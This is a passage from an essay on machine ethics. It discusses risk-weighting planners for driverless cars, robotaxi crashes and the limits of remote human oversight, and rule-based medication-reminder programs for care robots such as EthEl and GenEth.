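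In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and with one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put much less risk on other road users than the selfish one did, especially on pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk was similar. In the simulated accidents, however, total harm to other road users was about the same under both planners.

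The test had other limits. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so nobody could test the responsibility term. The risk estimates covered uncertainty about where other people would go but not errors by the car's sensors. When the journal version appeared in February 2023, the planner had run only in simulation, and TUM (2023) said tests with a research vehicle would follow.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. For example, a driverless car might overtake a slower car through the other driver's blind spot and cut in. The planner would rate the manoeuvre as safe because it has the car's planned path, but the other driver doesn't know what is coming and may react badly. Tolksdorf and colleagues also report an earlier objection that some of the planner's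 principles can directly conflict.

A simulation of 683 scenarios tested a car that could minimise its own risk, everyone else's risk, or both together. Compared with minimising only its own risk, minimising both raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk gave the worst overall result because it increased the car's own risk so much. At a T-junction, the car turned in front of approaching traffic when it minimised only its own risk, but waited when it minimised both.

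This is better evidence than a thought experiment would be that the way a car weighs people's risks changes the risks they face. But the other road users still didn't respond to the car, and the researchers set by hand how well those road users could predict it. Neither study shows how commercial robotaxis weigh risks.

### Whose attitude to risk the car should have

Adding up expected harms also assumes an attitude to risk. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, points out that standard methods make a machine *risk neutral*, meaning that it goes by the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, however widely they vary. Many people, by contrast, will accept a somewhat worse average to rule out a very bad result, and Thoma thinks this is often neither irrational nor immoral.

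Thoma describes a driverless car approaching someone who is stumbling at the roadside, while another car with two people in it comes up behind in the next lane. If the driverless car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. Staying gives 0.003 expected deaths and changing lanes gives 2 × 0.001 = 0.002, so a risk-neutral car would change lanes. Thoma expects that many human drivers would stay, even with time to think, because they would want to rule out killing two people.

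Suppose a designer is settling 100,000 such cases at once, and the cases are independent of each other. Always staying in lane leads to about 300 expected deaths, and always changing lanes leads to about 200, with only a 0.7% chance of more than 250. Staying in lane seems unreasonable for the designer. So a cautious driver and a careful designer can disagree about the same manoeuvre, even if they have the same facts and value every life equally.

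Thoma calls this the *moral proxy problem*. If the car acts on behalf of its user, it should perhaps share the user's caution, and buyers might even choose how cautious it is. That would respect reasonable disagreement, but it would almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. If the car acts on behalf of designers or regulators, it should be risk neutral. Companies or governments would then control choices that individual drivers used to make, and passengers would be subject to decisions they would not have made. She thinks both answers have serious drawbacks.

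Robotaxis make the second answer more attractive. Their passengers don't own or maintain the car, and many ride in a different one each time. It would be odd for a pedestrian's chance of survival to depend on which passenger was inside. Most of the people at risk in Thoma's example are outside the car, which weakens the strongest argument for letting users choose, that the decision belongs to them.

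The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which may not be true for a fleet that shares software. If the program consistently underestimates how fast cars approach from behind, the true chance of a crash might be 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Changing lanes would then cause about 400 deaths, and the designer would have chosen the worse policy 100,000 times. The possibility of such a mistake would be a good reason for some caution, even for the designer.

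### What lawmakers and designers can settle beforehand

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing rules for these choices. In 2017 a government-appointed Ethics Commission published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life ahead of animals and property. In an unavoidable accident, cars must not distinguish between people by features such as age, sex or physical condition, which rules out one of the strongest preferences found in the Moral Machine experiment. The commission forbade offsetting victims against each other, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It also said that people who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

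The commission said that a genuine dilemma between one life and another depends on the actual situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people in it. It concluded that nobody can therefore standardise the decision or program it in a way that is beyond ethical doubt.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving nevertheless requires a system that avoids and reduces harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what could be harmed and put human life first. If every option endangers human life, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. Under these rules, a car must be designed to hit a parked, empty car rather than a child. The rules don't settle the choice between options A and B, since both endanger human life and neither depends on the cyclist's personal characteristics. The commission's rule about people who are not involved may favour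 B, but this is doubtful because a cyclist is also taking part in traffic.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a performance standard by requiring the government to write safety principles that aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard works best in ordinary situations, because people know a lot about how a careful driver behaves. In the cyclist example, a careful driver would probably wait behind the cyclist until there was room to pass, rather than choose A or B. Geisslinger and colleagues use a similar case to illustrate their maximum acceptable risk, and their planner also stays behind the cyclist. Many apparent dilemmas may disappear if arriving later is an option.

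Waiting has drawbacks too, though, and a car that accepted no risk would never move. The standard is also less useful in the last second before a crash, because an engineer can learn little from a driver's reflexes about how to distribute harm.

Another approach bases the car's conduct on the duty of care that drivers owe each other. The Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes and his collaborators have developed driving principles of this kind. The car must not endanger people who are behaving properly. If someone else creates a danger, the car should do what it can to prevent a collision without breaking its duty to a third person. In Scheutz's example, the car would brake as hard as possible and not swerve into the occupied parked car. It could swerve into the parked car if nobody were inside.

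This gives a clear answer before anyone has built the car. The boy will probably die as a result, but the answer may still be right, because the person in the parked car did nothing to become involved, and most of us rely on other drivers not to steer into us when something goes wrong.

The duty of care gives no guidance when the car owes the same duty to everyone it might hit. If a tyre bursts and the car will hit either the cyclist on its left or the one on its right, neither has a better claim to be spared. Thoma mentions that a coin toss seems fairer than letting the harm fall on one person for certain, although the two are equally good on the standard calculation. A designer could program a random choice for such cases, so even these can be settled in advance.

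Relying on law alone is difficult because laws need so much interpretation. Goodall notes that if legislators let a car cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, the computer still needs definitions of "obstruction" and "safe" that work with uncertain sensor readings.

People can settle the principles and their weights beforehand, but the car still has to estimate whom it is endangering and by how much. The Munich planner has a narrow form of machine moral judgement, because it represents harm, equality and responsibility and trades them off while driving, using weights that people chose. A car that stays in its lane and brakes for everything does not represent these principles or trade them off.

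### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because the company had not properly told regulators about the dragging.

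The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash for Cruise and found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after that kind of collision, which is normally sensible. One camera captured the woman's legs, but the system didn't correctly classify or track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

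On this account, the car's mistake was one of perception rather than a lack of concern for the woman. Suppose that engineers had added an excellent moral reasoner to the same car. The perception system would still have reported that something had struck the side of the car and that nobody was underneath. Given that report, the reasoner would have compared a blocked lane with a short, apparently harmless move to the kerb, and it would probably have pulled over too. The case involved no dilemma, since everyone agrees that the car should have stayed where it was.

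A human driver might not have seen the woman under the car either, so that explanation is not quite complete. The human would have stopped because they had just hit something and did not know where the pedestrian was. This is a judgement under uncertainty, and it can be expressed in terms of expected harm. Let *p* be the probability that someone is under the car, *h* the harm of driving over them, and *c* the harm of blocking the lane. Moving makes sense only if *p* × *h* is smaller than *c*. Because *h* is enormous and *c* is usually small, the car should stay still even when *p* is quite low.

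A car could do this calculation itself, and one that represented harm to people might be more likely to detect that a pedestrian had disappeared from its view. But its engineers could also do the calculation once, months earlier, and program every car to remain stationary after a possible collision with a person. Cruise did something closer to this in November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars to change their collision-response software so that they would remain stationary in a case like this one.

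The crash is therefore weak evidence that cars need moral judgement. It is better evidence against judging a car's ethics by the dilemmas its designers have considered. The designers had decided what the car should do after a crash, and their decision was reasonable for the kind of crash that the software had mistakenly identified.

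## Whether a human can step in when a machine needs help

A remote employee who knew that a pedestrian had gone missing might have kept the Cruise car where it was. But the car would have had to wait for an answer before moving, and someone would have had to be free to give one. People who want humans to keep making the moral decisions rely on *human oversight*, meaning any arrangement that lets a person supervise, advise, correct or stop the machine while it works. How reliable it is depends on how fast the overseers respond, whether they are paying attention, how many machines each of them handles, and how often they are right.

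### What the person is there to do

The word "oversight" covers jobs that have little in common:

| Arrangement | What the person does | Example | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over | Steers, brakes or moves the machine | A standby driver in a Level 3 car | Problems that somebody can see coming many seconds ahead |
| Advising on request | Answers a question or suggests a path | Remote staff at a robotaxi company | Choices that can wait while the machine stands somewhere safe |
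| Authorising in advance | Sets rules or permissions before the situation arises | A doctor's list of drugs that a robot may give | Split-second choices, if somebody foresaw them |
| Stopping the machine | Halts it or switches it off | An emergency button on a hoist | Cases where standing still does no harm |
| Reviewing afterwards | Studies what happened and changes the machine | A software recall | The next case, but not this one |

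A human can advise a machine on slow choices, such as whether a stopped car may cross a solid line or whether a care robot may give a painkiller. In a split-second choice, the machine can only follow rules that people have already set. Stopping to wait for help can also hurt people, for example if a robot stops while lifting a patient or a car stops in front of an ambulance.

Robotaxi companies rely mainly on advice from remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is one of seven replies to questions from the American senator Edward Markey. It explains that remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can only give a truck information or suggestions. The truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. In its reply, Tesla says its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving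 a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training. At Motional, the car can propose a plan for a person to approve. This is a kind of authorisation, but it comes at the last minute and so takes as long as advice does.

The companies insist that giving advice is not driving. Koopman disagrees in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that a remote employee who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving, even without a steering wheel. He thinks one could even argue that the car drops from Level 4 to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it gets help. A car that stops and lets a person decide whether to proceed also isn't acting as an artificial moral agent at that moment, however sophisticated its software.

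### How far a car travels before anyone can act

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 of how long people need to take back control of an automated car, and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 30 mph would travel roughly 36 metres in that time.

Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and at that speed the slowest would have covered about 800 metres. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers with five seconds' warning decided faster than drivers with seven, but generally made worse decisions. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking back control.

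Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the typical one-way delay between a car and its remote staff as about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. A car at 30 mph covers 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and a little over 3 metres in 250.

Waymo compares this delay to the blink of an eye, but it is only the time a signal takes to travel. Somebody still has to receive the request, look at the scene and answer. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If that means five seconds, a car moving at 30 mph would cover 67 metres before it got an answer. Waymo says remote assistance isn't meant for avoiding collisions, which the car has to do alone.

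A crash in Santa Monica shows this division of labour. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student on foot, who had minor injuries. After the collision, a remote employee in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb. A remote employee could not have helped with the braking, but was well placed to get help for the student and decide when the car should move.

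The exact length of the signal delay is probably less important than it sounds. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a car is already standing still. It matters much more when someone is driving the car remotely, and Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

One way to save time is to have a person watch constantly, ready to act. Uber tried this with its test cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

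The NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was still about 100 metres away. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and, to avoid false alarms, had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking.

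The employee was supposed to make up for these weaknesses. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the crash, and braked only after it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

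Even careful people have trouble monitoring machines for occasional failures. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its pointer, and they missed more of them after half an hour. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people supervised an automated system while doing two other tasks. They caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when its reliability was constant. This is a problem for using human supervisors as a backup, because machines get harder to supervise as they get better and more consistent.

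In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged the employee but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for this position, in which a person takes the blame for a system she had little control over. A company can satisfy a demand for oversight by putting a human in the car without making the car much safer.

Boredom is less of a danger for Waymo's remote staff, because they don't watch the cars but wait for requests and answer them one at a time. This also means that nobody is watching when a car makes a mistake without sending a request. Remote staff can still lose focus. Aurora's work 12-hour shifts, day or night, though with breaks. Waymo assesses its staff partly on how quickly they handle requests, which may encourage quick answers to questions that need more thought.

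### Seventy people for three thousand cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per person. That may be enough on an ordinary day. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars request help or how long each request takes, so the figures here are hypothetical. If each car sent a request every half hour and each request took one person 20 seconds, 33 people would be busy on average. But if 800 of those cars started sending a request every two minutes, those 800 alone would need 133 people.

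Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm this. Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline:

- From noon, cars began to meet dark signals without notable trouble.
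- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and staff took longer to answer. Some cars stood at junctions and waited.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, totaling at least 53 hours. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* adds that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

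City officials said the evening was worse than these figures suggest. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* mentions 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections, some allegedly blocking emergency vehicles. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand. But the head of the city's emergency department testified that police had to help clear Waymos from at least four intersections and that one of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with the company, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

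Accounts of the cause differ as well. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, whereas Waymo blames the backlog of requests. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered three possible causes: a lost connection, poor management of the queue, or cars rejecting all the advice staff sent. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answered requests could matter as much as the speed. Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman's view that this was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

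A single car that isn't sure about a junction should probably wait a few seconds for a human to advise it. But all the cars ran the same software and met the same failed traffic lights, so they all became cautious at once. The average number of cars per employee is a poor guide to how a company will cope when many cars need help at the same time, and blocked roads do the most harm during a disaster. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

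Waymo has since made two main changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now sets off an internal alert, so managers can respond earlier. Staff can also mark a whole region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. This probably improves human oversight, even though a person no longer confirms what happens at each junction. One well-informed person can decide about the power cut once, and hundreds of cars can act on the decision without waiting.

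The engineering professor Billy Riggs told CBS News at the time that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, that regulators had required the connection, and that less human interference would make things safer. He may be right about dark traffic lights, where a simple rule applies, but that doesn't mean less interference is safer when the car has no good rule to follow.

### Rules since the power cut

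California has responded with new regulations, summarised in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an emergency zone, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Remote staff must meet licensing and training standards. The DMV's announcement mentions no limit on how many cars one remote worker may serve. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

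The 30-second rule would have helped the official who was on hold for nearly an hour. The emergency zones also make sensible use of people, because officials at a fire know things that no car can detect.

The new reporting rules may miss many long stops, though. California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies must report each "immobilization", defined as a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes, gets an answer from a remote worker and drives on does not meet that definition. Neither would more than 96% of the long stops during the power cut.

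Federal rules are less advanced. Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has told companies that it is unacceptable for their cars to get in the way of emergency workers. He also plans national tests of how driverless cars behave, Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill on the same problem. Its supporters say it would set nationwide standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

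### When the person gives the wrong answer

A prompt answer from an attentive person can still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to wait. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

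This case doesn't fully support either side. The car did what defenders of oversight want, because it noticed a doubtful situation, stopped and asked, but it would have done better to ignore the employee's reply. Local human drivers didn't set a good example either, since six vehicles passed the bus in all, several of them before the employee answered. Waymo's cars have also made this mistake at other times. The company had already recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a further case on 25 March 2026.

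*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office in March 2026, discusses the incident and reports the seven companies' answers to his investigation. All seven had said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's staff thought the school bus incident cast doubt on this. They asked whether the employee had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an old picture. The NTSB hasn't determined the cause yet, but the employee's location suggests that Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, which Markey criticises at length, wasn't to blame.

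A car can reject dangerous advice when its own sensors detect the danger. If someone suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car can wait until the cyclist has gone. But the car in Austin requested help because it couldn't tell whether the signals were active, so it also couldn't recognise that "No" was a dangerous answer.

A designer could reduce this problem by treating the two answers differently. A wrong "Yes" from the employee would delay the car by a minute at most, but a wrong "No" could kill a child. So the car might accept a single "Yes" but require a second person, or another look after a few seconds, before acting on a "No". The same reasoning about unequal harms would have kept the Cruise car still.

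Markey's staff also found that none of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff step in. Waymo argues that the raw number isn't a useful measure, because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. That may be true, but the company could still publish how many requests people did answer and how often their answers were wrong. Motional disclosed only that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, which doesn't show how often people help overall. Without knowing how often people step in and how often they are wrong, outsiders can't tell whether human advice makes these cars safer overall.

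### Home robots with a person behind them

Remote help looks much more promising for home robots than for cars because a home robot can usually wait longer for it. If the robot can't determine whether a patient should have a second pill, it can wait a few minutes for a nurse. Some companies even let their staff operate the robot remotely.

In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid household robot. When Joanna Stern tried it for the *Wall Street Journal*, a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. The company planned for NEO to do some chores alone and for staff to operate it for those it hadn't learned. NEO is not a care robot, but the same arrangement could let a trained carer in another city help someone wash or dress.

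Having a person control the robot remotely solves several of the problems with oversight. The operator is paying attention because she is doing the work, and she can notice things that nobody programmed the robot to look for. If the patient pushes the spoon away, a person sees it. But each operator can run only one robot at a time. A care home short of staff would need as many people as before, though they could live somewhere else and serve several homes in a day.

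The main drawback is the loss of privacy. An operator needs a live view of the home, and a care robot is most useful in the places where people least want strangers to look. In 2022 Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that workers hired to label pictures from test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner had shared some of them on social media, including one of a woman sitting on the toilet. The people in the tests had agreed to be recorded, but they presumably hadn't expected this. A patient with dementia may not be able to agree, and her visitors may not know that anyone is watching.

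1X says its staff can connect only with the owner's permission, that owners can close off rooms, and that the software can blur people in the picture. These are good protections in an ordinary household, but in care they can prevent an operator from helping. A patient who has fainted can't give permission, someone may fall in a bathroom she has closed to the robot, and an operator can't tell from a blurred face whether a person is in pain. A patient could agree in advance to exceptions for emergencies, but then the robot has to detect an emergency before it lets anyone look.

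A robot that only asks for advice could send a short description or one photograph instead of live video. This protects privacy better, but the robot then chooses what the nurse sees. If it sends a photograph of the untouched breakfast but not the patient's face, the nurse may reasonably conclude that the patient isn't hungry.

### Deciding when to ask

Except for constant watching and remote operation, these arrangements share the weakness that Sparrow noticed in machines that call a human when they face a dilemma. The machine must first detect a problem, so the person can help only with the problems it detects.

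If people step in only when the machine flags a situation, oversight is limited by how many of the situations needing a person the machine flags. Suppose it flags 60% of them and its staff handle 95% of those correctly. Oversight then deals properly with 57% of the situations that need a person. Staff who never made a mistake would raise that only to 60%.

A machine may not need moral judgement to know when to call for help. A smoke alarm wakes people without representing the value of their lives. Similarly, a machine might call for help whenever a crude trigger fires, such as low confidence in what its sensors show, physical contact, a long unexplained stop or a loud cry. The car in Austin didn't need to understand what children are owed to stop and ask about the bus, and the failure came after it asked.

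Contact would also have been a good enough trigger for the Cruise car if the company had programmed it to stay put after any impact until a person had looked at the pictures. Waymo told Markey that its cars alert staff to a possible collision within about 100 milliseconds but are designed to pull over with or without confirmation. Pulling over is sensible after a scraped bumper but dangerous if someone is under the car. Waymo's cars may respond differently to collisions with people, since the one in Santa Monica stayed in its lane until a person directed it to the kerb.

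Crude triggers can fire too often, as they did during the power cut, or miss situations that need a person. Suppose that one situation in 10,000 really needs a person, and that a trigger catches every one of these but also fires by mistake in 1% of the others. Staff would get about 100 false alarms for each real one, and they would probably come to expect a false alarm each time and respond accordingly. A less sensitive trigger would produce fewer false alarms but miss more of the real cases.

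A machine that calls for help when its confidence is low won't call when it is confidently wrong. One that calls in response to contact or noise can miss neglect, which often produces neither. A designer can add a timer that calls a nurse if a meal is untouched after an hour, but only if she has thought of untouched meals. The claim that designers can't foresee everything therefore still applies, but in a weaker form, because they only have to know which signs should make the machine call someone who might know the right response.

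People other than the staff who run the machine can also raise the alarm. A passenger can press a button, a police officer can ring the company, and a nurse can look in every two hours. Scheduled visits are especially useful because they don't depend on the robot detecting a problem, and a patient who has stopped eating because she is confused probably won't press a button. But a care home with too few nurses will be tempted to cut these visits once it has a robot.

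## What care robots must notice and decide

A nurse who looks in on a patient every two hours checks whether anything is wrong and decides what to do. A robot that looks after the patient between those visits has to do both. It can fail by not noticing that the patient needs help, by noticing but doing nothing useful, or by acting against the patient's wishes.

| | Not noticing | Noticing and not acting | Acting against the person's wishes |
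|---|---|---|---|
| A fall | A resident falls in the bathroom, where the robot has no sensor | The robot sends an alarm to a phone that nobody is carrying | It calls an ambulance for a man who only wants a hand up |
| A missed meal | It counts the meal as eaten because the plate came back | It records an untouched plate in a file that nobody opens | It keeps pressing food on someone who feels sick |
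| Refused medicine | The patient hides the pill in a napkin | It accepts her refusal of a heart drug and tells nobody | It reports a skipped vitamin to her doctor |
| A fourth glass of wine | It doesn't know that she has taken a sleeping pill | It knows about the pill and pours without a word | It refuses a healthy woman who is enjoying her evening |

A care robot neglects its duty if it fails to notice a problem or fails to act on one. Acting against someone's wishes is a different wrong. A robot designed only to avoid neglect will often act against people's wishes, because the safest way never to miss a problem is to treat every refusal as a problem.

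The remedies differ too. Better sensors help a robot notice more. When a robot notices a problem and no one responds, the fault often lies with the care home, and moral reasoning in the robot won't fix that. Moral judgement is most relevant when the robot knows the facts and must choose between a person's welfare and her wishes, as in Scheutz's painkiller case, where it must also choose between her welfare and its orders.

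### The fourth glass of wine

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine an elderly person at home asking a robot for a fourth glass of wine. They use the example to argue against the idea that moral reasoning would let robots prevent their own misuse. If the robot fetches the wine, the person may be misusing it to make a poor health choice, or it may be a good robot because it did what its user asked. They think anyone who wants robots to take part in such decisions must first be able to say clearly what a good robot would do.

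Formosa and Ryan reply by asking what a human relative would do. The answer depends on things like how drunk she is, but they think the relative should usually get her the drink, since we don't normally override other people's choices to make them healthier.

This seems right, but it helps their case less than it might appear to. If the answer is usually yes, a robot with no ethics at all, which fetches whatever its user asks for, will usually do the right thing. The case for moral judgement then has to rest on the exceptions. She may have taken a sleeping pill, or fallen last week after three glasses, or she may have dementia and not remember the three she has already had.

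A more awkward exception arises if she told the robot that morning not to let her have more than three glasses of wine. Whatever the robot does now, it acts against something she wanted. It could remind her of what she said and then pour the wine if she still wants it, which is probably what a tactful friend would do. A designer could write that rule in advance. It would be harder to write a rule for a limit her daughter set, because the robot would need to determine whether the daughter has any right to set one.

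### How EthEl handles a refusal

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built EthEl, a program for patients who refuse medicine (Anderson and Anderson, *Machine Ethics*, 2007). It decides when to remind a patient to take a drug, when to accept her refusal, and when to alert an overseer, who would usually be a doctor.

EthEl represents three duties, which the Andersons took from a standard list in medical ethics:

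- to prevent harm to the patient (*nonmaleficence*)
- to promote her welfare (*beneficence*)
- to respect her autonomy

These are *prima facie* duties, meaning each one holds unless another outweighs it in the situation, but a list of them doesn't determine which one takes priority when they conflict.

The Andersons had a computer learn the answer from examples. They started with a related dilemma, in which a patient turns down a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept this or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a whole number for each duty, from +2 (fully satisfies it) to −2 (seriously violates it). With three duties and two options, there were only 18 possible cases. The Andersons gave the program four of these cases with the right answers, which they took from a book on medical decision-making, and the program searched for a rule that fitted all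 four.

The program found a rule that the health worker should challenge the patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit. The rule also gave the right answer in the other 14 cases. But the Andersons assumed that experts in medical ethics agreed on the right answers, so the result shows that the program could generalise from four cases, not that the answers were correct.

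In EthEl, alerting the overseer takes the place of trying again. The overseer enters five things for each drug:

- when the patient should take it
- the most harm that missing it could do
- how many hours that harm would take to happen
- the most good the drug could do
- how many hours it would take to lose that good

The inputs in this example are invented, but the scale and the rule are the Andersons'. Suppose a patient ignores a 10 am reminder to take a drug. Missing the drug could do considerable harm, rated 2, within four hours. If the harm builds up evenly, by 11 am alerting the doctor scores +0.5 on preventing harm and staying silent scores −0.5. The difference is 1, which is enough to count as harm if the smallest step on the scale is one point. Alerting the doctor also slightly violates the patient's autonomy, but the rule lets harm override that, so EthEl alerts the doctor at 11.

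Now suppose that missing the drug does no harm, but the patient would lose a considerable benefit, also rated 2, over eight hours. The difference in benefit grows by half a point an hour. A mild loss produces a difference of at most 2 (+1 against −1), and a considerable loss can produce a difference of 4, so a threshold of 3 separates them. The difference reaches 3 after six hours, and EthEl alerts the doctor at 4 pm. With a vitamin whose benefit is rated 1, the difference never exceeds 2, and EthEl accepts the refusal.

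EthEl uses the same method to time its reminders, and issues one when the rule ranks reminding above not reminding. This should stop it from nagging patients about drugs that hardly matter.

In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) report that they programmed a rule of this kind into Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao could find the patient, bring her the medicine, talk to her and e-mail the overseer. As far as the Andersons knew, it was the first robot to base its actions on an ethical principle.

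The 2010 version of the rule no longer requires that a patient's decision be less than fully autonomous before the robot challenges it. It assumes that the patient is a competent adult and has the robot challenge her decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely set back her welfare. Suppose that a patient understands her illness and refuses a drug because she finds its side effects worse than the disease. If her refusal would harm her, the robot would still accept it under the 2007 rule but would e-mail her doctor under the 2010 rule.

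One could defend the e-mail, since it forces nothing on her and a good doctor might only ring to check that she understands the risk. The bigger problem is that EthEl couldn't apply the 2007 condition properly. The Andersons say that a fully autonomous decision needs enough understanding and freedom from things like pain, the effects of drugs and irrational fear. None of the five inputs covers these. EthEl has information about how much the refusal matters but not about why the patient refused, which a human carer would probably start by asking her.

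It is also unclear what EthEl's moral judgement adds. Anderson and Anderson say it minimally qualifies as an explicit ethical agent because it calculates the best action from a principle. But the doctor supplies all five inputs beforehand, so anyone could work out the time of the alert before the patient had refused anything. In the first example, the doctor could have got the same result from a clock and the instruction "tell me if she hasn't taken it by 11". The principle does save the doctor from setting a separate timer for every drug, and it lets the robot explain why it sent the e-mail. Both are useful, but they don't show that the robot needs to weigh duties while it is with the patient.

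### How GenEth learns a principle

EthEl's duties and scale were fixed from the start. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a more general program that also builds up the duties, in conversation with an ethicist. They used it for medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and driving. Their worked example is about driving, but the method is the same in each domain.

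The question in the example is whether a car should take control from its human driver. The ethicist describes a case, says which features matter and how strongly each is present, and gives the right answer. GenEth then subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one. These are the six cases, with the difference on each duty:

| What the driver is doing | Better option | Avoid collision | Stay in lane | Respect driver's autonomy | Keep to speed limit | Prevent imminent harm |
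|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Drifting in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
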